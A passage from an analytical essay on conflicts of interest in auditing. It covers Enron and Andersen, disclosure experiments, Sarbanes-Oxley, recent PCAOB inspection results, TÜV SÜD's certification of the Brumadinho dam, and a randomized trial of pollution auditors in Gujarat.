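Evidence on firm size is also mixed. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which people perceived well-known auditors as more independent, but other studies found that size made no difference. Although they strongly criticize the system, they conclude that there is only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality.

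### Consulting fees and the proposal of 2000

The SEC had tried to deal with one of the three pressures before Enron fell. In June 2000 it proposed barring auditors from selling their clients several other services, including designing financial systems and running internal audits.

Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, a letter drafted by Duncan that called Andersen's wider role "valuable to the investing public". Forty-six members of Congress questioned the proposal, and some threatened the SEC's funding. The five big firms' combined spending on lobbying rose from $6.0 million in 1999 to $9.0 million in 2000, then fell to $5.9 million in 2001. Levitt gave way and let auditors go on selling most services as long as their clients disclosed the fees. He later called this the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

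During the hearings, the industry's lobbyists had pointed out that nobody could name one audit that consulting had tainted. Moore and colleagues reply that nobody can prove that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but researchers established the danger of smoking by comparing large numbers of people, and similar comparisons of companies have not settled whether consulting taints audits.

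Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies paying their auditors relatively more for other services showed more signs of managing their earnings, such as just meeting analysts' forecasts. A year later Hollis Ashbaugh and colleagues found that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured fees and earnings. William Kinney and colleagues found no clear link between companies having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for financial systems or internal auditing, the two services at the centre of the SEC's proposal. Companies that bought more tax work from their auditors had fewer corrections, while those that bought more unspecified services had more. Moore and colleagues read this study selectively when they list it among the evidence that consulting biases auditors.

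Large consulting fees may still influence an individual partner, as they could have at Enron. But the evidence for banning auditors from selling other services to their clients is weaker than the laboratory evidence that auditors favour whoever they work for, and under a ban clients would still pay their auditors for the audit.

### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is a popular compromise because it lets a profession keep its income while appearing to warn the public. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in 2005 with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, others when the estimator guessed high.

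| Adviser's situation | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers inflated their advice by about $4 more when the conflict was disclosed. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to make up the difference, and they earned less than they did without a warning. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and also felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

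Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang showed in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the person receiving the advice could also punish the adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many who knew they would have to disclose the conflict turned it down so that they could say they had none. Advisers in the original experiment had no such choice, much as auditors can't choose not to be paid by the client.

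An auditor could refuse consulting work, so disclosing the fees for it might have discouraged it over time. In the spring of 2001 Enron disclosed that it had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, but this didn't help investors, who couldn't tell from those figures how much to take off Enron's reported profits. Standards for evaluating AI models have the same problem when they rely on evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest.

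### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, both of which Andersen had audited. The act made chief executives personally answerable for their companies' accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations in a profession that had largely supervised itself.

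| Pressure on auditors | What the act changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clients hire and fire | Independent directors on the audit committee choose the auditor; the lead partner rotates every five years | The company still pays, can still switch, and can keep the same firm indefinitely |
| Auditors take jobs with clients | A firm can't audit a company whose top executives left its audit team within the past year | Less senior jobs, and any move after a year |
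| Firms sell other services | Ban on several services, including financial systems and internal auditing | Tax work, with the audit committee's approval |

Moore and colleagues are a little unfair in dismissing much of this as improving independence in appearance rather than in fact. The act limits clients' hiring of their auditors' staff, but they describe the rule as a limit on auditors hiring their clients' staff, and so conclude that the act did nothing about auditors who join their clients. They also recommend that audit committees choose the auditor, which the act already required of listed companies. That requirement is an improvement, since the managers who prepare the accounts no longer formally choose who checks them. But the directors on the committee still work for the company, and they may rely on those same managers to tell them how the auditor is doing.

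An audit committee also depends on what the auditor tells it. Two of the directors who investigated the collapse for Enron's board, Powers and Troubh, found that Andersen had not alerted Enron's audit committee to weaknesses in the company's controls.

Moore and colleagues would go much further. Under their proposal, audit firms would only do audits. A client would hire a firm for a fixed period of perhaps five years, with no power to fire it, and then have to switch to another. Auditors could not take jobs with their clients, and would work out their own figures before looking at the company's. Moore and colleagues also describe a market alternative from Joshua Ronen, in which companies would buy insurance against losses from false accounts and the insurer would hire the auditor. The insurer would want a strict audit because it would have to pay for those losses, and investors could judge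 from the premium how far it trusted the company.

### Why reform stopped there

Moore and colleagues explain the limits of reform with what they call issue-cycle theory. A small, well-organised profession wins favourable rules and defends them as serving the public interest. Few people object, because each investor loses only a little from a biased audit and would need a lot of time to fight it. Eventually the profession goes too far and causes losses too large to ignore. Politicians respond to the outrage with a visible reform, the public loses interest, and lobbyists go back to working on the details.

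The lobbying figures fit this pattern. The four surviving firms spent $8.0 million in 2002, while Congress was writing the new law, and $5.2 million in 2003. Mandatory rotation of audit firms also failed. The PCAOB raised the idea in 2011, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it in 2013, and the PCAOB dropped it in 2014.

Recent events also look like the end of a cycle. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that an auditor test their financial controls. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), the proposal would raise the threshold for the largest class of company from $700 million to $2 billion and exempt all companies below that class. Most listed companies would be exempt.

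But accounting firms earn money from those tests, so they are unlikely to be the main force behind ending them. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) identifies corporate managers as the requirement's long-standing opponents. The current administration is also cutting regulation in many industries that had no scandal like Enron. Issue-cycle theory predicts that reforms will erode but not when, and almost any theory of American politics would also predict that erosion.

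### Rotating the audit firm

The European Union adopted mandatory rotation of audit firms, which the United States had rejected. Since June 2016, its rules have limited a firm to ten years with the same listed company, although countries can allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The EU also capped an auditor's fees for other services at 70% of the average audit fee.

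Much of the useful evidence comes from Italy, which has required companies to rotate auditors since 1975. Italian auditors could serve a client for up to three terms of three years each. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors became more conservative in their last term, when they could not be reappointed. This is some of the best evidence outside the laboratory that the prospect of keeping a client affects auditors' judgement.

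In another study, Cameran, Jere Francis and others found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than later, presumably because the new auditors were still learning how the company worked. Outgoing firms also charged unusually high fees in their final year. If three years is a typical learning period, the five-year limit that Moore and colleagues suggest would leave only two years of better audits out of every five. Both studies use patterns in reported earnings to estimate quality, so neither provides direct evidence of biased judgement.

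The wider EU rule is harder to learn from, because it applied across the continent at once and countries chose different limits. It didn't prevent the scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion of its cash turned out to be missing. EY had audited the company for about ten years. Germany responded by abolishing its longer limits, but a ten-year limit is a weak defence against the slippery slope that Moore and colleagues describe, which takes four years.

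### An audience whose views are unknown

Another remedy is to change whom auditors must convince. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, asked people to write down their thoughts on contested issues such as capital punishment before discussing them with a stranger. Participants who knew that the stranger was liberal or conservative moved towards that person's opinion. Those who did not know the stranger's views considered more sides of the question and tried to anticipate objections.

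An auditor normally knows that the client wants a clean report and that the partner wants to keep the client. Even a well-meaning partner can bias the auditor's judgment by giving an opinion too early. Jeffrey Wilks found in 2002 that auditors who learned a partner's opinion before reading the evidence interpreted the evidence more in line with that opinion than auditors who learned it afterwards.

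Moore and colleagues therefore want auditors to answer to respected experts whose views they can't easily guess. They say Andersen's Professional Standards Group could, in principle, have held its auditors to account, but everyone knew Bass's views, including Enron, which asked for his removal. A better system might assign a reviewer at random from a large pool and keep the name secret until the audit team had written down its conclusion. That would have made it harder for Enron to complain about the reviewer.

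The reviewer would also need the power to stop an audit report. Andersen's specialists reached the right answer about the Raptors, but the audit team could ignore them, so it made no difference. Moore and colleagues want the law to protect such groups, but they cite no trial of this arrangement in a working audit firm. Predictability is also useful, since companies reasonably expect auditors to treat the same transaction the same way each time.

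### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB's inspectors review a sample of each large firm's audits every year. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that auditing has improved greatly by this measure.

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
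|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, and inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky. The rates are also a poor measure of bias, because an auditor can collect plenty of evidence and still read it in the client's favour. Tetlock's work suggests that auditors, who know what inspectors look for, may learn to satisfy them without judging any better.

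EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions the Big Four's results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He argues that earlier progress pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for the four firms in 2025, not 8%, and puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. That calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspections became easier, or the selection of audits to inspect changed.

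Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The board dated the four reports over nine weeks, with EY's last, whereas a year earlier it had dated all four on the same day. The smaller firms' results do little to support his suspicion. BDO's rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than EY's, and nobody thinks BDO has more political influence. Greater leniency towards all firms, or a general improvement in auditing, would fit the figures better than favours for the Big Four.

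The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair that July and later replaced most of the board. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, according to CFO Dive. The board has set a 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC must still approve. Penalties against auditors fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

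The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Its new five-year plan directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). That focus makes sense for a smaller agency, but a softened audit often causes no visible damage until the company fails, and Andersen's approval of the Raptors would have looked harmless by that test in the spring of 2001.

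The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denies wanting to weaken auditor independence. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he said in June (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). Hohl is a former EY partner, and the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. Kramer wants to know whether officials with such ties stayed out of any decision about EY's report. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts ties of this kind between an auditor and a client, though the two men's backgrounds are not evidence that they interfered.

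Audit committees could check some of this. The law keeps the PCAOB's draft findings secret, but audit firms may show them to the audit committees of the companies they audit. A committee could ask its auditor for the draft and compare it with the published report. It would then know whether any findings had been removed, but not whether the inspectors had been right to propose them.

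## The Brumadinho dam and its certificates of stability

On 25 January 2019 a dam full of mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil. The mud buried a canteen where workers at the Córrego do Feijão iron mine were eating lunch, and it killed 270 people. Bereaved families count 272, because two of the women who died were pregnant. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable only months earlier.

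The argument over this dam is largely about one number, whereas Enron's accounts depended on many judgements, so it is easier to see here where the finding became less severe.

### How close the dam was to failing

Tailings are the wet, finely ground waste left after a mine has extracted its ore. The Brumadinho dam had grown in stages over several decades, with each new bank resting partly on the waste behind the one below. As a result, the waste largely held itself up, unlike the water in an ordinary dam, which is held back by a wall.

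A dam like this can fail by liquefaction. If loose, waterlogged waste is squeezed or shaken faster than the water can drain away, the water takes up the load, friction between the grains drops, and the waste begins to flow. Engineers therefore calculate the dam's strength in "undrained" conditions, with the water trapped inside. The "peak" undrained strength is the most stress the material can bear before it gives way.

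The usual measure of stability is the safety factor:

safety factor = forces resisting a slide ÷ forces driving it

A dam's safety factor compares the strength resisting a slide with the forces driving it. An engineer calculates this ratio for many surfaces along which the dam might slide and takes the lowest result. At 1.0, the strength and the forces are equal and the dam is on the point of failure. Vale's own auditors had recommended a minimum of 1.3 for liquefaction under peak undrained conditions.

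In August 2018 TÜV SÜD sent Vale a 126-page audit that put the dam's factor of safety at 1.09. Emerman (2019) explains in *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* that the weakest surface ran from the top of the dam almost to its foundation, so the whole dam would fail at once.

| Safety factor | What it is | Loss of strength that would bring it down to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
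| 1.5 | Minimum in Canadian dam guidelines | 33% |
| 1.3 | Minimum recommended by Vale's auditors | 23% |
| 1.09 | TÜV SÜD's result for the dam | 8% |
| 1.05 | Threshold that TÜV SÜD applied | 5% |

The last column is simple arithmetic that assumes the driving forces stay the same. Emerman uses the Canadian figure as his benchmark. That may be a little harsh, because engineers often accept a lower factor for undrained conditions, but 1.09 was also well below 1.3.

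### The firm that refused and the firm that signed

Tractebel, an engineering firm owned by the French company Engie, also assessed the dam and refused to certify it. Vale then told Tractebel that the firm would no longer carry out the regular inspections, citing "divergences in the criteria" for judging safety. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* attributes this account to Brazilian prosecutors, who relied on unnamed witnesses. BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that two firms lost the work after refusing to sign.

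The prosecutors allege that this was a habit. Vale had created a geotechnical unit to improve safety after another of its dam disasters, in 2015. The prosecutors say this unit replaced outside auditors more than once because the auditors would not make "spurious declarations".

Vale's stated reason may have been sincere, since a client that honestly thought 1.3 was too strict would also prefer an assessor who agreed. But sincerity would not have made the people living below the dam any safer, because the opinion that counted was still the one from the firm willing to sign. If the prosecutors are right, Vale replaced a whole firm, while Enron had only moved one awkward specialist to other work.

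TÜV SÜD had its own reasons to accommodate Vale. It held contracts with Vale worth €4 million at and around the site. Under one of them, signed in December 2017, it was to assess the risk of liquefaction and propose remedies, so it was advising on the problem as well as certifying the dam, much as Andersen sold Enron both consulting and audits. The sum was tiny for a company with annual revenue of about €2.5 billion, but Vale must have mattered a great deal to the São Paulo engineering consultancy that TÜV SÜD had bought in 2013 to enter Brazilian mining. The BBC reports that investigators found some evidence that inspectors worried about losing the contracts if they refused to certify the dam.

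Investigators seized the inspectors' emails. On 13 May 2018, as the team finished its liquefaction studies, one inspector wrote, "Everything points that it won't pass." Two days later someone wrote that the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position." In June an attempt to reduce the danger at the dam failed. According to the BBC, the inspectors' analyses fell short of the required level for months, until the inspectors "solved" the problem by changing how they certified the dam.

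### Four places where the finding softened

The clearest change was to the threshold. Methods for calculating a safety factor make simplifying assumptions, so their answers differ slightly from the exact one. TÜV SÜD's engineers cited research showing that a factor above 1.05 was enough to cover this error in Spencer's method, which they used. The dam's factor was 1.09, so they concluded that it was stable with respect to liquefaction.

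The argument's arithmetic is correct, but it allows only for errors in the method. A safety margin exists mainly because nobody knows exactly how strong the waste is or how much water it holds. Even an accurate method can give the wrong result if the estimates of strength and water content are wrong.

The auditors openly reported why the dam's monitoring data were poor. Some of the piezometers, which measure water pressure in the ground, had shown water levels above the surface of the dam. Others had readings above the "attention level", but the records were so inconsistent that the auditors couldn't interpret them. None of the inclinometers, which detect sideways movement, had been installed correctly. Cows had trampled most of the internal drainage tubes, and workers had fitted some of the siphons upside down. Earlier audits had listed many of these problems, but Vale had not fixed them.

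The calculations therefore made the dam look safer before anyone compared the result with a threshold. The engineers used average values for the strength of the waste, although a slide needs only one sufficiently weak surface. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". If the parameters for the Brumadinho dam were optimistic, even its safety factor of 1.09 was too high. That factor was still below 1.3, so the dam could be certified only against a lower threshold.

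The scope of the assessment was also narrow. Nobody had studied the ground under the dam before it was built, and without a seismological analysis the auditors had no information about what might set off liquefaction. They recommended further study of both. They also made the certificate conditional on Vale avoiding certain activities, including explosions nearby. The BBC points out that explosions are hard to avoid in mining country. The assessment therefore excluded one of the more obvious dangers, although the dam was still exposed to it.

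The certificate omitted most of the engineers' remaining qualifications. TÜV SÜD's engineers had written that the dam was stable in one scenario, by one method, with average strengths and a threshold of 1.05. Emerman reads this as a claim only that the safety factor was above 1, not that the dam met accepted standards. The certificate was called a "declaration of stability", and Vale told investors that all of its dams had one. After the collapse, Vale cited its regular internal and external audits, which it said had found no sign of an imminent rupture.

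### What the engineers knew when they signed

In the Andersen case, most of the damaging documents date from after the firm had approved the accounts. Here, some date from before TÜV SÜD finished its audit, so they are better evidence of what its staff were thinking.

| When | What staff or the company wrote | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2018 | The dam won't pass | Knowledge that it failed the usual test |
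| 15 May 2018 | The figures leave "us" vulnerable | Knowledge of the consequences for the firm |
| August 2018 | A factor above 1.05 is enough | Reasoning towards a wanted answer |
| 9 November 2018 | "This dam has a liquefaction problem" | Knowledge of the danger, but not necessarily of its size |
| 27 January 2019 | "Don't worry" about three other certified dams | Fear of scrutiny after the collapse |
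| 12 March 2019 | The parameters were optimistic | An admission of error, made with hindsight |

The email of 13 May is the hardest to reconcile with unconscious bias. Its author knew the test and expected the dam to fail it. According to reports in the Brazilian press in 2019, the author also predicted that Vale would pressure the team and ask whether they would sign if the dam didn't pass. People who favour a client without noticing don't usually predict the pressure to do so.

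The engineers' argument for 1.05 looks more like motivated reasoning, since they built a justification that a colleague might accept and supported it with published research. But Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" fits them only partly. They may have come to believe in the looser rule, but they must have known they had switched to it, because they had already applied the stricter one and seen the result.

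The November email's reference to "a liquefaction problem" is ambiguous. It could mean that the dam was about to collapse, or only that its waste was of a type that can liquefy, which the audit didn't hide. In the January message, an employee reassured his boss that the collapse had affected the three other dams too, which the BBC takes to mean that nobody could now check the work. Like the shredding at Andersen, the message suggests that people feared an investigation, but it doesn't show what they had believed when they signed.

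An engineer could also have known that the dam's safety factor of 1.09 was below the accepted minimum and still sincerely thought that it would not collapse. The dam had stood for more than forty years, and Vale had stopped adding waste to it in 2016. Some of the staff were probably in this position. They deceived others about whether the dam met the standard, and they may have convinced themselves that the shortfall did not matter.

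The email of 15 May shows a hint of ethical fading, because it describes the inspectors, not the workers in the canteen, as being in a vulnerable position. But this is one sentence from an internal discussion about a certificate, and the engineers who tried to stop *Challenger* from launching didn't mention the astronauts either.

If the prosecutors are right about Tractebel, assessor shopping and pressure from the client fit the evidence better than honest disagreement does. Engineers do differ over which safety factor is appropriate, and honest disagreement would be more plausible if TÜV SÜD's staff had argued for 1.05 before they ran the numbers. But they turned to that figure after the dam had missed the higher one, and other firms that looked at the dam would not sign. Assessor shopping and client pressure would also reinforce each other, because an assessor who sees a rival lose the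 work for refusing to sign learns that it could lose work the same way.

TÜV SÜD had also certified other dams for Vale, and refusing to certify the Brumadinho dam might have cast doubt on those certificates. Moore and colleagues describe the same kind of escalating commitment at Andersen.

### The American case against Vale

In April 2022 the SEC, which could act because Vale sold securities in New York, accused the company of fraud (SEC, 2022). It alleged that Vale had manipulated several safety audits since 2016 and obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates. It also said Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet international standards while telling investors that the company followed the "strictest international practices". Vale raised more than $1 billion in American debt markets during this period.

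The SEC's complaint focuses on Vale rather than TÜV SÜD. It alleges that Vale knowingly relied on unreliable laboratory data, concealed important information from its auditors, and removed those who threatened its ability to get a certificate. If Vale did hide information, some of the audit's optimism may have come from Vale's data rather than the auditors' judgement. But hidden data can't explain the change of threshold, because the auditors had seen the 1.09 figure.

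Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reported that Vale denied the allegations and promised to defend itself vigorously. Eleven months later, Vale settled for $55.9 million, which consisted of a $25 million penalty and repayment of gains with interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). For comparison, the SEC said Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion after the collapse.

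The settlement doesn't establish that Vale committed knowing fraud. Vale neither admitted nor denied the settled claims, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of every claim that Vale had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent. The remaining claims did not depend on what anyone at Vale knew. Parties often settle on such terms to avoid a trial, so the outcome isn't evidence that Vale was innocent either. The settlement leaves open whether Vale deliberately extracted a false certificate, which is the question that matters most here.

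### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD has consistently denied responsibility and says that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, but the BBC reports that the first analyses fell below the official level for certification. Both accounts could be defensible if the law left the minimum safety factor for undrained conditions to the engineer's judgement. A factor of 1.3 would then have been accepted good practice but not a legal requirement. This would strengthen TÜV SÜD's legal defence but do less to reassure anyone relying on the certificate.

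TÜV SÜD also says in its defence that the declaration described the dam's condition on the day the declaration was sent to Vale, and that it had told Vale in the accompanying report to avoid drilling, heavy machinery and detonations. Witnesses at a Brazilian Senate inquiry said that there had been detonations near the dam on the day it collapsed.

Safety certificates often carry conditions, such as a bridge's weight limit. But these conditions protect people only if the operator can keep to them and others can see them. The people in the canteen could not have known that the dam's stability depended on nobody using explosives nearby. If the auditors thought a working mine was unlikely to meet the conditions, they should have refused to sign.

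It is also uncertain whether the conditions would have saved the dam. A panel of engineers working for Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that slow deformation inside the dam, together with a loss of strength after heavy rain, had caused the collapse without any explosion. In 2021 researchers in Barcelona, working for Brazilian prosecutors, identified drilling on the dam on the day of the collapse as a possible trigger. The second explanation suits TÜV SÜD much better, because the company had warned against drilling. Both groups worked for parties with a stake in the answer, but they agreed that the dam had been close to failure, which is consistent with a safety factor of 1.09.

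### The trials in Munich and Brazil

About 1,500 survivors, relatives and affected municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million. According to their lawyers, the claimants include over 100 children who lost a parent. They argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused the certificate, the authorities would have evacuated communities and workers would not have gone into the mine. An attempt to settle failed in 2021.

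The trial resumed on 2 December 2026 after a six-month break. Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* reports that the court set aside three days, the last on 10 December, to hear two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer. Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, describes the Brazilian witnesses as engineers who certified the dam. The judges mainly want to establish what data the German engineer had seen and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from them. These questions matter because the defendant is the German parent company, which held only an indirect stake in the firm that did the work.

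According to Knauth (2026) in *Unfall*, the first witness, one of the Brazilians, testified that colleagues had regarded the German engineer as something like a superior. The witness also said that he faces criminal proceedings in Brazil, so he has an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to those above him. His testimony may still be true, but that interest is a reason to look for documents that support it.

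Jan Erik Spangenberg, a lawyer for the claimants, says that Brazilian staff had doubts and gave the German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards. If he is right, the sequence resembles the evening before the *Challenger* launch, when Thiokol changed its recommendation after managers stepped in. Much would then depend on whether the engineer convinced the staff with a technical argument or told them to sign anyway. Spangenberg says expert reports already make the facts clear, but the court-commissioned technical reports had not arrived by the week before the hearing, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026).

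Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent killing. They have not brought charges, and the time limit expires in January 2029. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a campaigning legal organisation that supports those affected and backed the original criminal complaint, is pressing the prosecutors to decide. According to its *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, the criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff in Brazil began in February 2026.

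The Brazilian charges include intentional homicide. In early June 2026 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Fabio Schvartsman, who was Vale's chief executive when the dam collapsed. On 16 June the same panel was due to consider appeals by one Vale engineer and three TÜV SÜD engineers asking it to dismiss the criminal case against them, according to Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*.

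The difference between the two countries' accusations is roughly the difference between knowledge and bias. In Brazilian law, intentional homicide can include foreseeing that people may die and accepting the risk, so prosecutors need to show that the accused recognised the danger. Negligence requires only that a careful engineer would have recognised it. Someone who had convinced himself that 1.05 was enough might therefore be guilty of negligence but not of intentional homicide.

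Neither charge deals with Vale's power to choose who inspected its dams. Convicting the engineers who signed the stability certificates might make others more cautious, but a mine owner can still drop a cautious assessor and look for another unless a third party assigns the assessors, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

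## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and a test of who chooses and pays

In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat began a two-year trial with two randomly assigned groups of factories. In one group, 233 factories could neither choose nor pay the auditors who measured their pollution, so they lost the kind of power that Vale had over its inspectors. The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), who designed the trial with the regulator, report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

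### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after government inspections failed to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

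The formal safeguards looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the manufacturers all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Manufacturers had gone to court to abolish them, complaining that the regulator did nothing with the reports. They lost in 2010, when the High Court ordered the regulator to put the data "to meaningful use", according to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

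The audits were also suspiciously cheap. At a textile mill, the most common type of plant in the trial, three visits with sampling and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants that still hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

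### Four changes at once

In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random from the licensed firms that had volunteered, and each plant had to accept the one it was given. They paid every auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.

They also arranged unannounced back-checks on 20% of the readings. Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges did not compete for these audits, so they had no business to lose by contradicting an auditor. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not where.

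Auditors' pay began to depend on their accuracy in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which put all the pollutants on one scale, and then averaged the scores. An auditor who matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

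Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it.

### Readings just below the limit

The auditors' misreporting was clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

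A cluster of readings just below a limit can appear without cheating. Plants may clean up just enough to pass, or officials may have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. But in either case, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have turned on their pollution controls for the day. This probably explains some of the difference between the auditors' readings and the unannounced back-checks, but it can't explain most of it, because plants in the reformed group had the same notice and their auditors' readings were much closer to the back-checks.

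Across all eight pollutants, the share of readings reported as within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in audits under the old system than in the back-checks. The reform cut this gap by about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors in the reformed group placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The 29% may be too low for the old system as a whole. Duflo and colleagues describe the back-checked plants in the old system as a random sample, but they note in a footnote that they gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed group. Those auditors had volunteered for closer scrutiny, so they may have been more honest than the rest.

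### How far to trust a passing result

An official using an audit report needs to know how often pollution measurements reported as within the limit were actually within it. We can roughly calculate this from the published figures.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
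| Highest possible share of the auditors' passing readings that were correct | 66% | 92% |

Suppose auditors take 1,000 readings under each system. Under the old system, they pass 845, but only 557 of the 1,000 are truly within the limit. Even if they pass all 557, the other 288 passes are false, so at most 66% of passes are correct. Under the reformed system, they pass 669 and 615 are truly within the limit, so at most 92% of passes are correct.

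These figures are best cases, because each clean reading that an auditor wrongly failed would mean one more false pass within the same totals. They also apply to individual readings, and each plant had about seven, so a plant that passed on every pollutant was less certain to be clean than the figure for any one reading suggests. For particulate matter alone, at most 44% of passes under the old system were correct.

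### The same firms under both systems

Because firms had to volunteer for the reformed group, the reform might have attracted more honest auditors rather than changed how auditors behaved. But some firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so their reports could be compared. If the reform had only attracted honest firms, each firm would have reported the same way in both groups, but the comparison showed a difference.

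The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired it, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all auditors. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked by making firms richer or making them feel observed, because either effect would have changed a firm's audits at all its plants.

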